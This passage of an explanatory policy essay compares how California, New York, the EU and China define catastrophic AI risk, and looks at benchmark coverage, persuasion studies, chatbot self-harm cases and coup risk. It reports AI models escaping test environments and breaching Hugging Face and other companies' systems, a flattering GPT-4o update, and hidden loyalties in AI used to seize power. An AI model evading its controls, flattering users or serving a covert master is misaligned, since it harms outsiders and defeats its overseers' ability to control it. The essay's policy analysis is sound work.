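4. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or evades the control of its developer or user.

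The law also excludes harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere, harm from lawful federal government activity, and drops in share value. Six hypothetical cases show how much harm these conditions exclude.

| Invented case | Large enough? | Single incident? | Listed conduct? | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With expert-level help from a model, a novice kills 60 people with a nerve agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
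| An unsupervised AI agent steals $1.2 billion from a bank | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A gang directs a model through an attack on a hospital, and 60 patients die | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| A chatbot's medical advice seriously injures 5,000 people over two years | Yes | No | No | No |
| Screening software built on a model wrongly turns away two million tenants, mostly from one ethnic group | No | No | No | No |
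| Personalised propaganda swings a national election | No | Doubtful | No | No |

In the last three cases, the harm is slow, dispersed, or impossible to measure in deaths or property damage. The chatbot hurts far more than 50 people, but one at a time.

The hospital case is more surprising, because the usual worry about AI and cyberattacks is that criminals will use it. Under the law's text, whether the 60 deaths count depends on how closely the gang supervises the model. If the gang picks the target and approves each step, the condition about human oversight seems to exclude the attack. If the gang starts the model and leaves it to run unattended, the attack probably counts. The answer isn't certain, because a lawyer could also argue that a model tricked into crime has evaded its developer's control.

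Other state laws still apply to the harms that SB 53 excludes. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists laws on companion chatbots, privacy, deepfakes, fraud and workers. But the excluded harms fall outside SB 53's own mechanism, which combines a published threshold, an assessment that informs the decision to release, and a penalty for a developer that ignores its own framework.

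The duty to report incidents is similarly narrow. Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if somebody dies or gets hurt. The breach at Hugging Face in summer 2026, the most discussed AI accident of the year, may have fallen outside the main law on AI accidents. It would have been reportable only if OpenAI's model had deceived the company to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

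SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It doesn't require anyone to review the definition of catastrophic risk, which sets out the harms the law counts, though the legislature can amend that definition at any time.

State senator Scott Wiener was the author of SB 53. A California Legislature analysis names three advocacy groups as its source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. They could use the companies' own lists as a model. The bill's three kinds of conduct match the three domains of the Frontier Model Forum's consensus, published a few months earlier. The legislature's findings also describe publishing a safety framework as an established industry best practice. The companies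 had therefore already agreed to discuss every danger the law covers, though this doesn't prove that legislators copied the industry's list, since both groups were drawing on the same research.

### New York's law before and after amendment

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version counted harms of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, and it barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. It applied only to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports.

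Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she agreed on changes with the legislature. According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, replaced the whole article with a text close to California's, including the definition of catastrophic risk. It lowered the casualty figure from 100 to 50, so more risks count. But it also removed the ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, so the law does less about the risks that count. The lower casualty figure therefore doesn't mean that the law became stricter overall.

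New York's law still differs from California's in a few ways. It requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle their thresholds, while California requires them only to describe their approach. Large developers in New York must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and share the office's costs. From 2028, the office must publish a yearly report with any recommended updates to the law, which could include changes to the definition of harm. The department has broad power to make rules, according to DWT, so it may eventually require more specific information from developers than California does.

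### Europe's named risks and its open-ended search

The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and reduce the risks they find.

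The Act doesn't specify which tests to run, but the Safety and Security chapter of the code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a procedure for choosing them. They must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, they define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's compliance framework has no tiers for manipulation, which seems inconsistent with this procedure.

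Developers must also list other possible systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code suggests examples such as discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, threats to democratic processes and concentration of power. Developers then analyse each risk on their list and decide whether it is systemic. If it is, they must assess it and say what level of risk they would accept, though they may use criteria other than capability tiers.

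Three of the invented cases that SB 53 does not cover would at least appear on a European developer's list of risks. The chatbot's patients come under public health, the tenants under fundamental rights, and the election under society as a whole or, more directly, harmful manipulation. But the developer could reasonably drop the tenants' case. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much older model could also have screened tenants unfairly, so the developer could conclude that the discrimination is real but not systemic. The European text is much broader than California's, but it still favours harms that need an unusually capable model, and the developer makes the first decision about which harms those are. It is also unclear whether anyone has good tests for the rest of the list.

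LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Commission approved the code, but that it is formally a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. LawAI considers the code and the Commission's guidelines together to be the most authoritative reading of the law short of a court ruling. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. A developer that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

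### How the European list got shorter

The Commission's AI Office ran the drafting. It appointed independent experts to chair the working groups and write the text, and about a thousand participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society commented on it. This process was much more open than any company's for choosing its own list, and the list in the text still changed a great deal in eight months.

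The first draft, from November 2024, named six systemic risks: the four in the final code, plus automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, from March 2025, discrimination had moved to a separate list of risks for developers to consider, and automated research no longer had its own entry.

Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that the draft code made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, although the Act explicitly names both. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, left the process because it thought the draft did too little to protect access to reliable information. Meta refused to sign the final text, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed the safety chapter but rejected the rest of the code.

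The July 2025 version gave the critics part of what they wanted. It didn't restore discrimination to the named risks, but it made the search for other risks, including those to fundamental rights, a required step with a record that the AI Office can inspect. The compromise is defensible, because testing a model can't by itself show that it violates rights. But the record of a perfunctory search will look much like the record of a careful one.

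The drafters took automated research off the list of named risks in early 2025, which seems odder in hindsight because Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for it. The loss-of-control category partly covers automated research, but SB 53 doesn't mention it. A laboratory that doubled its pace of research would not create a catastrophic risk under California law just by doing so, because faster research is not one of the law's three kinds of conduct.

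### China's official list

Chinese regulators began with the content that AI systems generate for the public. Rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and require services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment. In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published detailed requirements for that assessment, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025.

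The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates core socialist values, such as by inciting people to subvert state power, undermining national unity or damaging the country's image. The other four cover discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, infringement of individual rights such as privacy, and inaccuracy in services where errors are dangerous.

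The document also requires a provider to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. For the first test, the provider samples at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. In a second test, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it shouldn't answer. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of another set on topics it should be able to discuss, including China's political system and history.

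Here the state has made nearly all the choices that California leaves to developers. It selected the harms, set a minimum number of questions for each and fixed the pass mark. The minimums roughly weight the harms, with each political or discrimination risk getting two and a half times as many questions as a privacy risk. The provider still writes the questions, but within narrow limits.

The Chinese requirements concern the content of services offered to the public, while SB 53 concerns what frontier models can do, so the two aren't directly comparable. A closer counterpart to SB 53 is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the same committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025. Like Western lists, its first version covers weapons, cyberattack and AI that escapes human control, but it also covers "cognitive warfare", information bubbles and challenges to the traditional social order.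 Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a joint framework that is much closer to American companies' lists.

Official lists agree most about mass death and differ on political harms. China counts criticism that threatens the state as a danger, the EU counts discrimination, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, counts neither. Governments also tend to exempt their own activities. SB 53 exempts lawful federal activity, and the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. An AI system that helped an intelligence agency watch millions of people could fall outside both laws.

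### Laws that enforce the company's own rules

Under SB 53, a covered developer chooses the test tasks for the harms on the law's list. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it defines thresholds, how it assesses whether a model has reached them, and what it does about the result. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly says that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures and that developers need only explain whether and how they manage the risks.

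The developer must then comply with what it has written, and the Attorney General can sue if it doesn't. Previously, a company could abandon such a promise without legal penalty. It can still change the promise, as long as it publishes any material modification and the justification for it within 30 days. The law doesn't require the new version to be as strict as the old one.

Suppose Alder's framework promises extra safeguards once a model solves 20 of its 40 hospital exercises. If the next model solves 26 and Alder releases it without those safeguards, Alder breaks the law. If Alder had first raised its pass mark to 30 and published an honest reason, the same release would probably have been lawful. A company with a strict, precise framework takes on more legal risk than one with a vague framework, because breaking a precise promise is easier to prove.

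*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement the law, defends its basic design. The report argues that companies should design their own risk management and disclose evidence for government bodies to check, because AI changes so fast that detailed rules might lock in bad practice and because companies hold much of the expertise. This argument depends on the government checks, which are the least developed part of California's system. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement would rest on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

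The EU gives the regulator more power, because the Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations and restrict a model's sale. But the code also starts with the developer writing a framework and defining its tiers.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's approach got its first public test within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company treated the model as High in biology but not in AI self-improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

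The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The framework required special safeguards for models with High cyber capability, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

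OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card. A spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

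The critics disputed both steps. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind the bill, thought the wording was not ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

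OpenAI's finding on autonomy rested on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the tests and ruled on the result, and outsiders could do little more than compare OpenAI's documents with each other.

SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but it doesn't excuse a failure to follow the framework on the same basis, so good faith alone wouldn't protect OpenAI if it had misapplied its own rule. A court might have to decide whether the system card explained the framework or changed it. If the card materially changed the framework, OpenAI had to publish the modified version and justify the change.

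The published record doesn't settle who was right. OpenAI's reading is possible if the framework was as unclear as the company says, but a company that writes an unclear safety rule shouldn't automatically get the benefit of the doubt. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible breach embarrassing because the law only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and tell the truth about it.

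### Proposals on the table in late 2026

California's government has since concluded that companies should not choose the standards alone. On 18 November 2026 its Government Operations Agency published recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered in September. Four outside experts advised the agency: Jason Goldman, a former White House digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

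According to the governor's office, the recommendations would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order a model to be shut down immediately in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as a model designing its own successor "without human input". Such a cap would add automated research to the dangers California law recognises, but the office's description is narrower than Anthropic's threshold, which a company can cross while people still choose the research questions.

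The legislature would have to enact most of these recommendations. Newsom leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Two related measures are already law. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors.

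The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a July bill from Republican Jay Obernolte, would create federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced an outline for a bipartisan AI safety bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Neither the bill nor the outline is law. In September, a coalition letter published by ARI (2026) asked the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards.

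In a policy framework from June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test for biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. It was asking governments to require the cyber tests even though its own safety policy has no threshold for that danger. The framework would keep a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's, but make any theft of model weights a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. Anthropic expects the list of tests to need changes, though the yearly review it recommends would, like California's, cover the criteria for which developers must comply.

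In October Anthropic reportedly showed lawmakers a draft federal bill. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, it would take effect only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. Critics cited in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) called the proposal autocratic and said it let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts.

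Any numerical threshold invites that complaint, including the one already in SB 53. The stronger objection is that the draft bill would use the same number for a different purpose. California uses 50 casualties to define which risks a developer has to study and write about, so a threshold that is too high means some missing paperwork. The draft bill, as reported, uses it to define when the government may intervene, so officials who expected a model to kill 40 people could not intervene.

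An emergency power also needs a trigger that somebody can recognise in time. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, points out that a law can authorise a shutdown in one sentence without settling what evidence justifies it or who may act on that evidence. If legislators give a state or federal agency that power, the agency will have to decide which test results show that a catastrophe is near. To do that, it will have to choose tasks and pass marks, as SB 53 left the companies to do.

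## What goes wrong when important tasks are left out

No list of dangers is complete, and many omissions never hurt anyone. Those that matter tend to cause trouble in four ways.

1. No safeguard takes effect, because nothing counts as crossing a threshold.
2. A clean test result reassures people about a danger that the test didn't cover.
3. Researchers keep working on whatever the existing tests measure, so neglected dangers stay neglected.
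4. The harm falls on people who had no part in choosing the tests.

When Alder's gang got its password by telephone, three of these things went wrong at once. The model was below the threshold, the managers were reassured by its score of 6, and the patients had never heard of the forty exercises. Real cases are less clear, and in some the evidence shows a gap in the tests but no harm.

### A breach before release

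In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The harm therefore arose during testing, while OpenAI's framework focused on release.

Under that framework, OpenAI needs safeguards during development only for a model rated Critical. For a model rated High, it has to reduce the risks only before release. At the time of the breach, OpenAI had rated none of its models Critical for cyberattack. OpenAI also publishes its test findings with each major release, so outsiders learn little about a model still in testing.

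At the earlier stage, OpenAI did monitor the internal use of its strongest models and their reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, but it didn't monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

This is a documented harm to outsiders. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI designed its tests, and the models also got into other companies' systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The gap in the framework was only part of the cause. Axios also reports that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. Setting an earlier threshold may not help if a company overlooks the warnings it already has.

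This was largely a failure of ordinary computer security, and nobody should need a capability threshold to know that a dangerous test must stay sealed off. A threshold covering testing would mainly have settled in advance which work had to stop and who could stop it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, partly closes this gap by setting out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

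### Short tests and long jobs

A day before the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported a different problem in a model trained to work on one problem for a long time. It reported that staff using the model internally saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from what it had learned, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

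A short test can miss such failures. Suppose a model takes an unwanted action at one step in a thousand, independently of what came before. The chance of at least one unwanted action is about 2 percent in a 20-step test and about 86 percent in a 2,000-step job. The test result would be badly misleading about long tasks, even though it is accurate for short ones.

Here a clean result on the old evaluations would have been falsely reassuring. OpenAI found the gap in them before general release, and its summary reports no damage to outsiders. OpenAI takes the experience as support for iterative deployment, releasing a model in stages and learning from each. This is sensible because no fixed set of tests will anticipate everything, but limited internal use is a safe way to discover failures only if the model can't reach anyone outside.

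### What 194,955 benchmark questions cover

Individual cases can't show how well tests cover the field as a whole. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this coverage in *Bench-2-CoP* by comparing public benchmarks with the EU's code of practice. The code lists 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and 9 propensities (things it tends to do).

The researchers reviewed documents from five large developers and chose five benchmarks reported in them, including MMLU, a big collection of exam questions. They added a newer benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. Human experts labelled 597 of the questions by the capabilities and propensities each one tests. Three AI models then labelled the same sample, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for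 propensities. The researchers used Gemini to label all 194,955 questions.

They also calculated each category's share of every benchmark and averaged the six shares, because MMLU alone supplies 59 percent of the questions.

| Category in the EU code | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
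| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

Two propensities, collusion and conflict between AI systems, also had no questions. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one question can count under several categories.

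An average share can conceal how narrow the coverage is. Bias makes up 92.7 percent of one benchmark, BBQ, and very little of the others:

(92.7 + 7.1 + 1.6 + 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 6 ≈ 17.2

BBQ supplies 96 percent of the bias questions. It covers nine characteristics, such as race and religion, and Prandi and colleagues describe its concept of bias as mainly Western. A model could do well on it and still discriminate by caste, and the people affected would have had no part in choosing the nine characteristics.

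The figure for hallucination is less impressive than it looks because most of those questions come from MMLU, where the researchers treat a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. The best-covered category therefore consists largely of ordinary exam questions. These questions also inflate the coverage of harmful manipulation, one of the code's four named risks, which Prandi and colleagues put at 88 percent because they count hallucination and bias as components of manipulation. Only 642 questions directly concern manipulating, persuading or deceiving. A regulator who saw only the 88 percent figure might conclude that manipulation was the best-tested of the four risks.

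The zeros need qualification too. OpenAI and Anthropic were already reporting SecureBio's biological tests, which appear in the study's survey of developers' documents but not among the six benchmarks it analysed, so the count of 17 understates what the two companies tested. Prandi and colleagues also leave out confidential evaluations, such as those by METR, arguing that such work isn't part of a standard public system of accountability. Their evidence shows that these public benchmarks revealed almost nothing about loss of control in 2025, but it doesn't show that nobody was testing for it. By autumn 2026, METR was assessing automated research inside Anthropic.

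Research effort may follow the tasks that are measured. The distribution of questions is consistent with this, but a count at a single moment can't prove it. Prandi and colleagues suggest a historical explanation, that AI safety researchers worked on visible failures such as bias and misinformation long before highly autonomous models existed. Persuasion is a clear counterexample, because researchers have studied it intensively since OpenAI dropped its threshold for it.

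### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

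In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 7 pence.

AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12, and its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

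*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, November 2026) reports a field experiment with much less alarming results. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which secretly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, that chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

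The two studies are compatible, since the first measures how persuasive AI is when people are already listening and the second includes the difficulty of getting them to listen. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting people's attention is difficult and changing their existing views is harder. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful to a campaign but is hardly a new kind of power. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI is superhuman at persuasion in studies but finds no evidence of it outside them.

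Developers can measure persuasiveness well enough to compare models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. So the claim that persuasion can't be measured is no longer a good reason to leave it out altogether. Setting a pass mark is harder, because OpenAI's criteria call for tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and the November result suggests that scores from paid conversations don't do this.

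A small effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. If a chatbot used by 4 million voters covertly moves opinion on some question by 1 percentage point, that is a shift of 40,000 people. If a campaign persuades 100,000 voters to have an open conversation with its own AI and moves opinion among them by 21 points, it gains 21,000. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that the experimental results would carry over, but it gives a reason to consider reach as well as persuasiveness. The company that runs the chatbot is best placed to influence those 4 million people covertly, and a threshold designed to stop customers from misusing a model wouldn't restrain the company.

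The two findings support regular testing, with results that outsiders can see, and perhaps a provisional trigger that combines persuasiveness with the number of users. They don't yet justify blocking a release because of a persuasion score, since the evidence shows a gap in the frameworks but not that the gap has caused harm. Developers can also add safeguards without setting a threshold. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI could raise people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, but that telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at spreading them. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them.

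### Self-harm and companion chatbots

The evidence of harm is more distressing when people talk to chatbots as friends or partners, whether those chatbots are designed as companions or for general use. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who had died by suicide that February, sued Character.AI, whose chatbots he had talked to for months. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide that April. Both families alleged that the chatbots contributed to the deaths. OpenAI denied responsibility.

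Before these cases, OpenAI's system cards already reported how reliably its models refused requests for instructions or encouragement to self-harm. But a vulnerable teenager may talk to a chatbot for hours a day without ever making a plainly forbidden request. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer.

OpenAI had already learned something similar that spring, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Tests before release had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific evaluation for flattery and released the update anyway.

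Both companies then added protections. Character.AI introduced a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line, built a separate model for teenagers, and in November 2025 stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations. OpenAI added parental controls. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That figure reflects how many people in distress use ChatGPT and doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their distress. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests before release.

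None of this involved a catastrophic threshold. Deaths in separate private conversations fall outside OpenAI's safety framework because they are too few, and outside its legal framework because that requires a single incident. A capability threshold would also have suited the problem poorly, because it measures the most a model can do, and the problem here was how a model tended to treat someone in distress. A more capable model might well do better. Self-harm is easier to test than several of the dangers that do have thresholds, so it was left off the list because of the size of the harm, not the difficulty of measuring it.

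The best reply, and a strong one, is that other rules cover these harms. Product liability law lets families sue, and a California law on companion chatbots, passed in October 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. These rules apply to the product and its users, which suits the problem better than a threshold for catastrophes. But they came late, and a lawsuit compensates a family only after a death. The missing safeguards were a good test of long conversations and a manager prepared to delay a release over the result, and neither requires calling the danger catastrophic.

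It is uncertain how far the omission caused harm. The deaths are documented, and OpenAI has admitted the weakness in long conversations. But the claim that the chatbots contributed comes from lawsuits, and nobody knows whether a better test would have saved either boy. The fourth failure, which is clearer, is that teenagers and their parents had no part in deciding what the companies tested.

### Abilities useful for seizing power

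For some omitted dangers, there is no incident to examine. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take control of a country. They start by observing that anyone who seizes power has so far needed many people's cooperation. Soldiers must follow orders and officials must keep the state running, so a plot can fail if enough of them refuse.

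Anyone trying to seize power usually needs help from many people, who can refuse. AI could remove this protection by doing their work. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways the danger might grow. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems, which would be skilled in strategy, persuasion, cyberattack and weapons development. If this is right, developers should test for abilities that would help someone seize power, and let outsiders look for hidden loyalties.

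Existing tests cover some of the same abilities, but they are mostly designed around an attacker outside the company with a limited budget. A head of state or an AI company's chief executive might have the unrestricted model, thousands of copies of it and the authority to give it orders. The usual safeguards can make this danger worse. For example, restricting a powerful cyber model to a few trusted users keeps it from criminals but gives those users an ability that nobody else has.

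Persuasion could concentrate influence in a similar way. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that influence might go to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that supply them, since a supplier can decide which positions its models will argue for. Equal access for customers wouldn't help in the second case. They also describe the opposite possibility, that cheap persuasion helps small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer rivals.

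The most serious objection to testing for "coup capability" is that nobody can measure the danger by testing a model, because whether an AI enables a coup depends on the army, the courts, and how many other people have comparable AI. A single pass mark would therefore be close to meaningless. Developers could still test parts of the threat, such as whether a model follows an order to conceal a crime from auditors, or whether it responds differently to the same instructions when they come from the chief executive. The EU's code mentions concentration of power among the risks a developer might identify, but doesn't require a test for it.

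Constitutions, criminal law and military discipline already guard against coups, but they rely on people to enforce them, and the argument is about what happens when those people are no longer needed. For now, the case for testing rests on reasoning and history rather than recorded harm, which makes it weaker than the case for testing long conversations. Still, waiting for an example to confirm the danger would be too great a risk for a society to take.

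### What a longer list costs

Each of these cases is a reason to test for more dangers, but nobody can test for everything. Suppose Alder can run 600 test attempts and divides them equally among the dangers on its list. A longer list leaves fewer attempts for each danger, so a clean result rules out less with 95 percent confidence. Suppose also that the test for each danger has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm, independently of the others.

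| Dangers on the list | Attempts for each | Success rate that a clean result excludes | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | Above 1.5% | 14% |
| 10 | 60 | Above 4.9% | 40% |
| 20 | 30 | Above 9.5% | 64% |

With twenty dangers, Alder's clean results mean much less, and most models will set off a false alarm. Staff who have investigated a dozen false alarms may not look hard at the next one.

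Safeguards also take money, computing power and time. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI estimated that its wider monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. The tighter security rules were very costly and caused major delays. Safety research was among the work that had to move to the new environments, though OpenAI moved it first. A false alarm that led to the same measures could therefore delay the research that makes models safer.

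The public also loses when a useful model arrives late. AI is persuasive because it gives people a lot of information quickly, which is also much of what makes it a good tutor. It can talk people out of conspiracy theories as well as promote them. A strict persuasion threshold might hold back both tutoring and debunking.

These drawbacks depend less on the length of the list than on what each entry requires. A false alarm doesn't delay anyone's model if the test's result goes only into a published report. A developer could also add several automated conversation tests for much less than the price of one more laboratory trial. A computer can run and score thousands of simulated conversations about self-harm, whereas Active Site needed eight weeks in a laboratory to test 153 novices.

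## Who decides now, and proposals to move the decision

At present, the company whose model is being tested mostly decides how long the list of dangers should be and what each entry requires. Outsiders write many of the test tasks, and since October 2026 some of them have worked inside the companies, but executives still choose most of the harms on the list, rule on the results and rewrite the policies.

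### Who holds each of the six choices

| Choice | Who makes it now | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms get a threshold | Company executives and boards | Legislators, for the harms a law names |
| Which threat model stands for a harm | Company safety staff | OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which approves that company's threat models |
| Which tasks stand for a threat model | Company safety staff, contractors such as Deloitte, and nonprofits such as SecureBio | Government institutes such as AISI, which build some tests |
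| Weights and pass marks | Company safety staff | Chinese regulators, for the content of public services |
| The ruling on the result | The chief executive, jointly with a safety officer at Anthropic | Boards, and outside reviewers who can comment |
| Changes to any of this | Executives and boards | Legislators, who require companies to publish changes |

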